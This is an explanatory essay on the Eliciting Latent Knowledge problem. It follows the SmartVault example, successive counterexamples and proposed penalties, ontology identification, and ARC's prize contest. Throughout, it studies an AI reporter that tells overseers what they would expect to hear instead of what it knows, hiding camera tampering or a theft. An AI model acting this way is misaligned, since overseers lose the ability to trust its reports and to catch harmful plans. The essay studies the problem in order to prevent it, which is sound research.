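Even one disagreement in 1,001 nights matters, because the search selects for plans that cause it. Suppose the search compares a million plans, and only three of them both fool people and score higher than every honest plan. The vault will carry out one of those three. If training has produced the human simulator, it answers "yes" to the owner's question and she lets the plan go ahead, so the search is as likely to choose tampering as it was before she had a reporter.

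### Whether the Bayes nets are too unrealistic

Christiano and colleagues defend the Bayes net against the common objection that no trained network will reason by such tidy inference. They argue, as they do for their other simple cases, that a method that fails here is unlikely to succeed on something messier. They add that an honest reporter is easy to describe in this case, so a good method has no obvious reason to fail on it. If anything, they expect messiness to make honesty harder to train.

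The argument also does not depend on using a Bayes net as the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the Bayes net "just one test case" and mentions another, in which an AI makes deductions from premises generated by a neural network. An earlier draft of the ELK report covered a much wider range of cases, and none of them changed the argument.

These replies defend the counterexample convincingly, but they do not address a drawback of using the Bayes net to teach the problem. A reader who remembers only the diagrams will underestimate how hard the direct translator is to specify, because the circles and arrows make it look as if every concept has its own place in the network and translation amounts to looking words up in a dictionary. Christiano and colleagues point out in a note that even a realistic human net would be too rich to hold the diamond's location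 in a single node. Later in the report, they say they worry most about mismatches too messy to describe with familiar abstractions at all.

### What readers took from the vault

The SmartVault example was easy to retell. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* recaps it in a few sentences for people who had not read the "hundred-page" document, describing a predictor, a planner and a screen that might be placed in front of the camera. The Alignment Research Center used the diamond again in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later restatement of the problem. But a story about burglary also encourages people to think about physical security. One reader suggested fitting the diamond with a light-powered security tag that would continuously prove its identity to the camera. That might improve a real vault, but it does not get an AI to report what it knows.

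Scott Alexander explained the problem to a general audience in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He begins with a language model that is asked what happens if you break a mirror and replies that you get seven years of bad luck. He supposes that the same model would call this a superstition if asked directly whether it was true. The example shows readers a familiar case of a system giving a wrong answer when it in some sense has the right one, before they have to imagine a vault run by a superhuman AI.

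He changes how the vault works. His AI learns by playing against simulated thieves, and people reward it whenever they can still see the diamond at the end. His version has no separate predictor and no search through predicted videos. He concludes that the AI was always "a reward-getting machine", which can get more reward by helping the thief than by stopping him. This is vivid, but it brings back talk of the AI's motives, which Christiano and his co-authors designed the example to avoid. It also loses their reason for saying that the AI knows about the tampering, which was that it correctly predicted the video.

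Alexander's thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens. This is easy to picture, but anyone could discover it by walking into the room, and the difficult cases for ELK involve tampering that people could not uncover. Alexander therefore tells readers to assume they live in "Security Hell", where they can never be sure that nobody has hacked their sources of information. This accurately summarizes the worst-case assumption. He is less accurate about the reason for it, saying that obvious fixes, such as hiring a good security expert, are too boring for ARC, when ARC's objection is that they might not work.

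Alexander's account conveys the Bayes nets least well. He says he doesn't know much about them and gathers from the picture that they belong to the broad class of "little circles connected by lines". He also describes the human simulator as ignoring what the vault's AI is thinking, although in the original it uses only the AI's forecast of the video. The difference would matter to anyone trying to detect a human simulator by checking which parts of the predictor it uses.

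Even so, Alexander's explanation on Astral Codex Ten gets the main distinction right. A reporter can either translate the AI's conclusions or say what a person would expect to hear, and even perfect training data do not determine which one developers get. But he overstates the effect of mistakes when he says that the AI will "definitely" learn to convince people if the data include cases where thieves fooled them. A training method that favoured honesty strongly enough could tolerate a few such cases.

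## How successive counterexamples narrowed the problem

The human simulator fits the baseline strategy's labels perfectly, so Christiano and colleagues first look for better labels. They want training cases in which a person watching the video would be wrong but the developers know what happened, because the direct translator would then have a lower loss than the human simulator.

### An operator who labels his own tricks

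A trusted person could create such cases by operating the vault by hand, trying to fool colleagues who watch the video, and then labeling the result himself. He can label it accurately because he chose his actions to have a particular effect.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and bases his plan on one of them. An observer who studies the same video and actions thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone used them, and decides that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the same wrong answer, while the direct translator answers correctly as long as the predictor has recognized the attack.

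The breaker responds with a better human simulator. This simulator still reasons entirely in human terms, but it searches as hard as it can, so it considers all 100 vulnerabilities and finds number 9. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, and in those cases the direct translator is also wrong. The new labels therefore give the direct translator no advantage.

Even the improved human simulator would miss an attack that people have no concepts for, such as one that uses an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. An operator could add this attack to the training data only by accident, and would be as surprised by it as the observer.

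This round solved the problem for facts that people could have worked out but overlooked, though not for facts missing entirely from the human model of the world.

### Science with AI assistants

The builder next tries to enlarge the human model. People do this all the time by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants trained through debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling might speed this up enormously. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods work as well as anyone could hope and that the assistants honestly describe what they find.

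With such assistants, an operator could learn the fact about transistors, use it deliberately and label the result correctly. A reporter limited to the original human concepts would get that case wrong in training.

The breaker's new counterexample concerns the amount of computation that training takes. Gradient descent changes a model in whatever way improves its predictions, while people doing science change it only in ways they understand, so there is no particular reason why both should need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues imagine a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train.

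Because a solution has to be competitive, developers can do only a limited amount of science, and the predictor may have learned things that this science would not uncover. The bad reporter now answers using the most accurate human-understandable model that this science can produce. It gives the right answer in every case that people and their assistants can check, and fails only if the vault exploits something beyond that model.

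"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that this gap in efficiency is only plausible, and that a builder might still show that people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. If so, the sequence of counterexamples would end here, with a solution that depends on the assistants working as assumed.

### When the best model has no diamonds in it

Imitative generalization might close the gap in compute, because it uses gradient descent to search for the changes to the human model that most improve people's predictions. In the best case, the operator would have the most accurate model that any method could produce with the available compute. The operator's labels would then expose a reporter that relied on a model built by science alone.

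This works if the search adds an account of transistors and leaves "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the most accurate model might not contain those concepts. Or it might keep the words but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. Christiano described this failure in March 2021 with his story about atoms, and it would leave the operator unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

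Christiano and colleagues do not think this leaves people stuck. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, a computer to run it on, and a display that lets us watch ourselves walking around. Discovering the program's rules unaided might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years. Locating ourselves in the running program might take only a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it.

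*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the hope that people would recognize the right correspondence as insufficient, because it can't describe how they would do so in any model the breaker proposes. The builder therefore still has the original problem. The model predicts extremely well, but a search for a reporter that fits the labelled cases may return a human simulator.

Over the successive counterexamples, the bad reporter has become much less bad, since it now uses everything that people could feasibly learn. The owner of a real vault might be happy with it, but it still fails the worst-case standard.

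### Looking inside the reporter

The breaker won all these rounds in much the same way, by improving the human simulator until it matched the new labels. People produce the labels, even when they have a lot of help, so a reporter that reproduces the best available human judgment fits the labels at least as well as an honest one. If both reporters give the same answers throughout training, a loss that depends only on answers can't distinguish them. The builder has to use some other difference, such as how large a reporter is or how it computes its answers.

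Christiano and colleagues therefore turn to regularizers. Training now minimizes

question-answering loss + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty matters. They assume that the labels contain no errors, so the first term is equal for the two reporters and training selects the one with the smaller penalty. The builder has to find a property that makes the human simulator more expensive than the direct translator in every plausible case.

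### Penalties on complexity and computation time

The human simulator has to contain the whole human model and a procedure for doing inference in it. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's concepts, so a complexity penalty might favour the translator. Developers could widen the difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need most of the human model.

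This fails if the predictor's model is large enough. The size of the human simulator depends only on the human model, while the definitions can get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones. Suppose the predictor represents the world as physical fields, and the owner asks how many people are in the room. The reporter has to translate fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into solid objects, and those into people. Honest translation eventually becomes more complex than the human simulator, as in the Game of Life example. Christiano and colleagues admit that physics doesn't have endless layers like these, but they expect other mismatches to have a similar effect.

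A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat. To answer even one question, the human simulator must do inference in the human model, while the direct translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already computed. With 10¹³ nodes to consult, lookup could also become slow. But the round with the operator forced the breaker to use a simulator that does the best inference it can, and the computation this takes may also grow as the predictor improves. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's own inference, and this advantage might last however large the models become.

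The breaker replies that the training questions may not require much inference. If the simulator can answer all of them with a modest, fixed amount of work, a large enough predictor again makes translation more work than simulation. Adding very hard problems does not necessarily help. If neither the simulator nor the predictor can decrypt a message, for example, the direct translator has no answer to look up. The builder needs questions that the predictor has already solved but that would take the simulator a great deal of work. Christiano and his co-authors could not rule out that someone could assemble such a data set.

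### Reading the answer before the video is finished

The predictor forecasts the video last, after working out the events the camera will record. A reporter that depends on the finished forecast is therefore suspect. The builder could penalize each reporter for all the computation the predictor has done by the time the reporter reads from it, plus the reporter's own computation. Without a penalty on its own computation, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

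Suppose a thief takes the diamond at minute 10 and leaves behind a screen with a picture of it, and the screen tears at minute 50. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can report the theft once the predictor reaches minute 10, but the human simulator can't determine whether a person will notice until the predictor reaches minute 50.

The breaker changes the order of events so that the thief tampers with the camera at minute 2, leaving no clue that anyone will ever find, and decides at minute 10 whether to take the diamond. At minute 2 it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without changing an answer, the reporter may learn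 it through gradient descent, and will then say at minute 2 that the diamond is safe, even if the thief takes it at minute 10.

Unlike a simple human simulator, this reporter also looks for evidence about where the diamond really is. Christiano and colleagues saw some promise in that, because if penalties can force every successful reporter to contain a direct translator along with some misleading shortcuts, people using imitative generalization might learn the two parts separately and discard the shortcuts. The researchers thought it plausible that they could strengthen the penalties enough, but put the chance below 50%.

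### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor, much as a dictionary is specific to one language. It might tell whether a diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce nonsense with a predictor whose nodes meant something else. The human simulator only needs to find the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder can therefore penalize reporters that work well with many different predictors.

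Christiano and colleagues justify this in terms of description length. People know roughly how the human concepts relate to one another, so an exact account of how the predictor represents them also reveals a lot about the predictor. Developers could then avoid counting that information twice. The algorithm, which they describe in an appendix, is similar in structure to Christiano's May 2021 proposal.

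The breaker's reporter gets around the penalty by memorizing the predictor. Before answering, it makes a quick check that it is attached to the predictor it expects. If so, it acts as a human simulator, and otherwise it answers nonsense. It works with exactly one predictor, so the penalty for working with many no longer touches it. Whether it wins depends on how much it had to memorize. In these invented figures, the human simulator takes 200 bits without the memorized part:

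| Predictor | Reporter | Bits for reporter | Bits for predictor | Bits that overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated | Direct translator | 300 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,050 |
| Complicated | Human simulator that memorizes the predictor | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Simple | Direct translator | 300 | 80 | 80 | 300 |
| Simple | Human simulator that memorizes the predictor | 280 | 80 | 80 | 280 |

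The direct translator does better with the complicated predictor, but when only 80 bits can be saved on the predictor, the savings are too small to offset the translator's extra bits.

The builder can combine penalties, so the breaker needs one predictor on which they all fail. It must be large enough to make translation long and slow, but simple enough to memorize easily. A model of low-level physics could be both, because it represents an enormous number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

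Even this predictor might not be simple enough. Besides the laws, it needs a description of how the atoms start out, including the atoms in people, and so all of its information about psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the builder's strategy, though they say the question "isn't completely settled". A human simulator reveals as much about the human part of the predictor as a direct translator does, so the direct translator can offset its extra complexity only by revealing more about the rest of the predictor.

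### Checking answers against one another

The remaining penalty applies when the reporter's answers about different cases are inconsistent. For instance, two plans might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably describing what people would notice.

Christiano and colleagues work out a subtler check with numbers. A robber intends to take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and lead to tampering with the camera. The predictor understands this, but people do not:

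| Probability when a plan uses the memory trick | Predictor | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The plan tampers with the camera | 49% | 1% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 1% |
| The diamond looks safe | About 50% | About 2% |

The human simulator takes the 50% from the predictor and explains it as a person would. A person considers tampering and a safe diamond equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each in 25% of cases. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports them in 49% and 1% of cases, and both together in about 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. The strong negative correlation in the simulator's answers shows that it is working backwards from the video with the wrong model, so developers could penalize it.

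Checks of this kind might be very hard to satisfy dishonestly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares them to a result in complexity theory about provers, who try to convince a checker with limited computing power. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question. Two provers who can't communicate have to give consistent answers without either knowing what the checker asked the other, so telling the truth is their best policy for a much wider range of questions than it is for a single prover. A reporter that doesn't know which cases developers will compare is in a similar position, and honesty might take the least computation.

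The breaker's reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for suspicious correlations, and adjusts the answers to remove them. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where the human model is wrong. Running the predictor many times would reveal this but take a lot of computation. If the predictor were 10¹² times the size of the human model, a model twice the size of the human one might reveal most of the same errors with relatively little computation. The adjusted answers could even look more consistent than honest ones, since the reporter can correct too far. Christiano and his co-authors did not know whether this would rule out consistency checks altogether.

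### The rounds together

| Strategy | Counterexample | What the round removed from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| An operator labels his own tricks | The reporter does its best inference in the human model | Facts people could work out but overlook |
| AI assistants help people do science | Gradient descent may learn the same facts more cheaply | Facts people can learn within the budget |
| Imitative generalization | The best model drops familiar concepts | The cost of finding an accurate model; matching its concepts to human ones remains |
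| Penalize complexity | Translation from a very large model is complex | Predictors close enough to human concepts for translation to be simple |
| Penalize computation time | Training questions may need little inference | Cases where imitating people takes more work than looking up the answer |
| Penalize use of downstream variables | What people will believe may be settled before what is true | Reporters that have to wait for the finished video |
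| Penalize working with many predictors | The reporter memorizes a simple predictor | Predictors that are complicated compared with the translation |
| Penalize inconsistency across inputs | The reporter learns to look consistent | Reporters that treat each case separately |

The later counterexamples are weaker than the earlier ones, and Christiano and colleagues say so about three of them. They thought the counterexample on computation time left "much more hope" than any before it, considered the one about memorized predictors unsettled, and called their argument about consistency "very far from watertight". The counterexamples about data rest on the general point that a good enough imitation of people fits any labels people can write. Those about penalties depend on guesses about which of two imaginary programs would be shorter or faster.

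The authors first thought the core of the problem was to find any loss at all that preferred the direct translator. By December 2021, several of their penalties seemed to do this in the simplest cases. They could no longer tell whether there was a fundamental difficulty or only a series of technical ones, and they thought nobody had produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty.

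The authors were most excited about another idea, asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. If the diamond is in the room at minute 10, it will probably still be there at minute 11. A direct translator's answers would follow this pattern because something inside the predictor does, such as a strong connection between two neurons that represent the diamond at those times. A human simulator's answers would follow it because the simulator searches for stories people find believable. The authors admitted they could not yet define such a "reason" or say exactly what they would do with one.

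The researchers who posed the problem would still use the strategies that counterexamples had defeated if someone gave them a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails afterwards probably fails by acting like a human simulator, giving the answers a person would give, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention. This reasoning would fail if developers trained any of the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree just for variety.

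### Ontology identification

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the AI reasons by inference in a probabilistic model that somehow corresponds to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. This case remained after the rounds on data, and all the penalties are attempts to solve it.

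The easiest examples of a mismatch between human and AI concepts come from physics, such as people who think in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes these examples as useful but unlikely. It also says physics would probably be one of the easier cases, since science might compete well with gradient descent and the right translation might be relatively easy to pick out. An AI could also use higher-level concepts than people do. For example, it might make long-term forecasts from principles of sociology that never mention what any individual wants or believes. It could still predict what each person would say, so training might produce a human simulator instead of a translation of those principles.

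Language models illustrate the messier mismatches that worry the authors most. Researchers recognize some of the structures inside them, but much of the rest is unfamiliar. The models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet, or some of their computation may have no short explanation. As models improve, it could become harder to tell whether their output reports what they have computed or predicts what a person would say.

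The other main difficulty the authors identify is learned optimization, in which a trained model does its own searching or learning as it runs. For example, a predictor might identify the kinds of objects in a room and train a small, specialized model to simulate them quickly. The small model could then contain knowledge that the rest of the predictor lacks. To report that knowledge, the reporter would have to solve a miniature version of ELK every time it answered a question. The obvious shortcut is to train a miniature reporter to give the answers people would give, but that miniature reporter would be a human simulator.

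Christiano and colleagues had three rough ideas for dealing with this:

- **Show people the inner model:** people could apply ELK to it directly, and the main reporter could learn from the answers they obtain.
- **Ask for evidence:** the reporter could supply a "certificate" with each answer, such as proof that the answer came from the fastest reporter that does well on the training questions.
- **Do nothing:** a good enough solution to ELK might carry over to inner models without any changes.

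They postponed the problem because they could not train an inner reporter to use a solution they did not yet have. They still distrusted research that assumes away either ontology identification or learned optimization to focus on the other. They regarded the two as loose families of counterexamples and feared that something important might fit into neither.

They were therefore "very uncertain" in December 2021 whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If it was 5%, completely solving ontology identification, the case they had studied closely, would have left nearly all of the work to do.

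### Earlier statements of the same difficulty

Other researchers described the mismatch between an AI's concepts and human ones long before ARC did. The earliest account Christiano and colleagues know of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), by Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't make plans until it resolves this "ontological crisis".

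*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that has unlimited computing power and is supposed to fill the universe with diamond. Although diamond has a seemingly precise definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four others, the programmers might be wrong about what carbon is ultimately made of. Or they might know this and still be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's model, a difficulty that also arises in ELK.

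Suppose the programmers avoid the search by allowing the agent to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The agent then sees evidence of nuclear physics. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the agent's webcam. So the agent tries to maximize diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer. A sensible agent would instead decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it.

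A definition on the forum LessWrong describes the task as getting an agent to pursue "the same external facts" while its representation of the world changes. This can require deciding what to value as well as translating between representations. A diamond maximizer that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts. Arbital compares this to people deciding how much a chimpanzee matters once they know that minds are made of parts.

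John Wentworth's "pointers problem" is closer to ELK. He asks which functions of the variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model. If the agent is the vault's owner and the other model is the predictor, a direct translator has to learn those functions. Christiano and colleagues consider his problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They also quote his view that the pointers problem makes up most of "outer alignment", the task of giving an AI an objective that would be safe to pursue.

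According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already discussed essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator in "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". He focused on mistakes in the labels and on the AI's world model including its overseer, whereas the paper focuses on the possibility that, even when every label is correct, training favors the human simulator because the human model is simple.

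When the Alignment Research Center announced the ELK report, it described the main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard. The precision came largely from narrowing the question. De Blanc and Arbital ask what an agent should pursue after its concepts change, which raises borderline cases such as carbon-14 and chimpanzees. Christiano and colleagues ask only for correct answers to plain questions from a model trained by gradient descent, and they specify a bad reporter that any proposed training method must rule out.

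"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes de Blanc's suggestion as based on bisimulation, which matches the states of two models so that matched states look alike and develop alike. If someone has tampered with the vault's camera so that it shows a quiet night, the method matches this state to a quiet night in the human model, because it looks and develops exactly as people would expect a quiet night to. The method therefore makes the same mistake as the human simulator. The report adds that de Blanc did not claim to have a solution for the worst case.

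"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" credits researchers at MIRI with caring about the problem long before its writers did. Its writers considered calling the report "narrow ontology identification" but chose a new name, partly because it would mean more to people who work on machine learning. They also found ontology identification very hard to state precisely, since they had no clear way to separate an AI that does inference in a learned model from one that does further learning of its own. But they acknowledged that solving the broader ELK problem probably requires solving many other difficulties too, so ontology identification might have been the more productive thing to work on.

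## The written statement, its undefined word, and how readers tested it

Christiano and colleagues put a short statement of the problem in an appendix to their report, so that a solver could work from it without the vault. It begins with the unaligned benchmark, which has three parts that the solver must accept as given:

| Symbol | Meaning | For the bridge adviser |
|---|---|---|
| M_θ | An architecture, meaning the layout of a network with adjustable parameters θ | A network that takes photographs and a vibration record and forecasts next year's vibrations |
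| ℒ(M_θ) | A loss | The average error of the forecasts |
| θ* | The parameters that an optimization algorithm selects to make the loss low | The trained adviser's parameters |

The loss could also measure how well a model predicts video or the labels humans give to images, or how well an agent performs a task in the real world.

The solver has to supply a modified architecture, M⁺, and a way to train it. M⁺ takes the same inputs as M and produces the same outputs, but afterwards it can also answer a question Q in ordinary language. Training M⁺ must take a similar amount of computation. The solver might minimize a new loss from the start, or train the original model first and then fine-tune it to answer questions. The solution succeeds if the trained M⁺ meets three conditions:

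1. It runs in similar time to the trained benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss ℒ is similar to the benchmark's.
3. When someone asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than another answer A′.

The first two conditions make the solution competitive. Suppose the original adviser makes a forecast in 10 milliseconds with an average error of 0.20. A modified adviser that takes 11 milliseconds with an error of 0.21 would presumably pass, and one that takes 10 seconds would not. The statement doesn't give a threshold, but a reply to one reader gave a rough idea: if training the reporter takes 10% of the resources needed to train the predictor, doubling that to 20% is not so bad. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could take far more, since its efficiency may depend on unfamiliar ones. In practice, according to the reply, competitiveness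 mostly means not changing how the predictor is trained.

The second condition also rules out an easy way to meet the third. An adviser that had learned nothing about bridges would never know a better answer than the one it gave, but its forecasts would be terrible.

The third condition compares answers, so more than one can be acceptable. If the adviser expects the girder to last about 11 years, "ten years or so" is acceptable, but "The girder is sound" and "I don't know" are not.

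One reader soon asked whether a solution had to work for almost any architecture and for a broad range of questions. The answer to both was "yes, approximately", though a method that worked only for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, would still be interesting. The reader thought these requirements made the problem unsolvable and decided not to attempt it. Another asked whether ELK was already solved if cost did not matter, since AI assistants could then teach people everything the predictor knew. The reply was that this probably wouldn't work without a lot more effort, though the counterexamples became less obvious and "weirder".

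### Recognizing knowledge without defining it

Christiano and colleagues say that most of the substance of the statement lies in the word "knowledge", which they do not define. They list seven features that a breaker should try to build into a counterexample. If a case clearly has all seven, they regard it as compelling evidence that the model knew better. The bridge with the hidden crack has them all, with invented figures for the errors:

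| Feature | In the bridge case |
|---|---|
| Q is plainly about something in the world, Z, both here and in the relevant training examples | Whether the girder is cracked |
| A and A′ are very different | "Sound" and "cracked" |
| Z has observable effects that people roughly understand | Cracked girders sag and may fail |
| The AI understands how people talk about Z | It can predict what engineers would say about an imaginary crack, and it answers correctly when they can find the real one |
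| Z matters to the original loss | Cracked girders vibrate differently, so the best forecast depends on the crack |
| Something in the AI's computation tracks Z, and this lowers the loss | One group of units responds to cracks, and without it the average error would rise from 0.20 to 0.35 |
| On this input, the AI's outputs do much better because A′ is right | The forecast has an error of 0.15, but would have an error of 0.90 if the girder were sound |

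An adviser that answers "sound" in this case has failed, and it is hard to see what a builder could say in its defence.

One reader asked how the fifth feature differed from the sixth. The fifth describes the task, while the sixth describes the model. Cracks affect a bridge's vibrations, but a network might forecast the vibrations without ever learning about cracks. The last feature rules out an honest mistake, in which an adviser tracks cracks in general but misses this one, and so makes a poor forecast for this bridge.

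The list is not a definition. A model might know something without meeting every criterion, and Christiano and his co-authors cannot test an arbitrary model for these features. They also allow that a case could have all seven and still leave people unconvinced that the model knew better. The builder would then try to explain why. The final decision rests on human judgment, which they call unsatisfying. They defend this approach by arguing that every known proposal fails in clear cases, and that researchers will have made significant progress by the time a case is debatable.

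That is a reasonable defence of a test for rejecting proposals. It helps much less with accepting one, because a proposal could pass every clear case and still fail in cases where people disagree about what the model knows.

Readers found such cases quickly. Suppose a plan has the vault build a second AI, which might later cut the sensors off from the world and feed them a simulation. *Is ELK enough?* describes a "lazy" predictor that stops tracking the real world once the second AI exists. If the owner asks whether she is watching a simulation, even a direct translator might fail to warn her, because the predictor never worked it out. In terms of the seven features, nothing in the computation tracks Z. The predictor must still have some idea of what the second AI might do, so the owner could ask instead whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. But as the post points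 out, this question is more indirect, and she may later need one that is more indirect still.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself later described a similar difficulty in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, in which a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether it is forecasting happy people or tampered sensors, and is unable to report which. ARC comments that this might not count as a failure of ELK, depending on how one defines some blurry words.

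The criteria also explain why ELK is hard to pose for small models. When a reader asked whether researchers knew all the latent knowledge of any existing network, one answer was that the problem only starts to apply to models clever enough to discuss hypothetical cases. It is always tricky to say what a model knows, but a capable model definitely knows many more things, so a failure is easier to spot.

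The feature about language serves a different purpose, as another reader's puzzle shows. The puzzle describes two worlds. In one, "Is there a diamond in the room?" has its ordinary meaning. In the other, people use the same words to ask whether they *believe* there is a diamond in the room. Nobody in either world has created a situation where the answers differ, so the training data are identical. The reader asked whether a solution must answer correctly in both worlds. The reply was that it should, and that the loss would therefore have to differ between them. The predictor could distinguish the worlds by predicting what people would say about imaginary cases where the two questions have different answers. If people could not say which meaning they intended, a wrong answer would not count as an unambiguous failure.

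### Narrow elicitation

The restriction to clear cases also applies to the questions. In narrow elicitation, people ask only about things they already understand, and the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was happening. The AI doesn't have to teach them new concepts or report important events that they have no way to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know why people in a predicted video look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded them. But the same video could show a moving picture placed in front of the camera, machines built to look like people, actors trained to seem happy, or people with some of their neurons controlled by tiny computers. In each of these cases, someone did extra work to make the scene look normal. An honest reporter must distinguish the ordinary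 explanation from all the others, but it need not describe what happened instead. Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer, because people would still learn that the ordinary explanation was false.

In one of several borderline cases, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. A reporter may attribute this to randomness, since people expect no further explanation. In another case, she asks him for the capital of France. A machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and it makes him say "Paris". Here people do have an explanation in mind, and it would be plainly wrong to report that Bob said "Paris" because he learned it at school.

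A chair raises the same issue. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields may have no notion of one chair that lasts from 7:05 to 7:06. It should still say that the chair is the same, because this explains why the chair looks the same. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a perfect match, "nothing has happened to it" is false, however one defines "the same chair".

Some questions are too unclear to answer directly, such as whether something an AI built from scratch is a strawberry, since nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as one. But people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed from an earlier plant, and so on back to a time before the AI did anything unusual, while the manufactured one has no such history.

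Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers like these would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. And nobody should have to ask whether a borderline case counts as a living, healthy person unless something has already gone wrong.

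To show how an AI could act on this, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sketches a chain of delegation. A person uses ELK to judge only what will happen to her over the next 24 hours. She compares possible versions of herself from tomorrow, such as one whose AI locked the door and one whose AI didn't, and chooses which to trust with the next decision. That person chooses a successor the same way. After 3,650 one-day steps, the chain reaches a decade ahead, and by then the delegate may understand questions the first person could not. The AI then acts on the delegates' judgments about the far future.

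One reader objected that the AI would have to predict this whole chain very accurately. An AI that predicts how future copies of itself will acquire resources can tolerate some errors, but small errors about successive delegates might add up to a drift in values. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge a related danger, that human growth could go wrong in a vast number of ways that the people involved wouldn't notice. They present the scheme as an illustration rather than a finished design, and would start with narrow elicitation even if people eventually needed something more ambitious.

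### What the statement leaves out

The restriction to plain facts lets Christiano and colleagues set aside much of what alignment theorists study. They list seven things that they are not trying to do:

- deal with the complexity or incoherence of human values
- worry about the incentives of powerful optimizers
- clarify "agency" or "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it
- find milder forms of optimization, or study how a measure stops being reliable once a system optimizes for it
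- design an AI that is good at philosophy
- specify counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise) or an adequate theory of decisions
- define "honesty", or what it means to really understand what a model is doing

They expect some of these problems to come up again on the way to a solution. They are waiting because it is hard to solve such a problem, or even to know what a solution should provide, without a concrete situation that needs one. The seven features of knowledge are an example of this. A breaker needs only one bridge where everyone agrees that the adviser is dishonest, not the theory of belief that a philosopher might want first.

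### The prize contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to try the problem, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. An entry could win without solving ELK, but it had to handle every counterexample that ARC had already published, so that anyone trying to defeat it would need to specify something new. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

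To make this standard usable, ARC condensed its counterexamples into nine properties of a difficult case. Most came from the report, such as the predictor being too large to translate quickly but simple to describe. One of the others was that, after tampering, there might be no further action that would reveal the problem. An entry had to work when all nine properties held at once, or show that some were impossible or contradicted one another. ARC also gave $11,000 to four people who had suggested strategies before the contest, and added the counterexamples for those strategies to the list.

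The announcement gave practical advice that the formal statement lacks. ARC advised contestants to look inside the model rather than rely on better data alone. It told them to expect a breaker to describe a model that deliberately minimized whatever loss they proposed. It also told anyone proposing a regularizer to check it on at least one concrete case with all nine properties.

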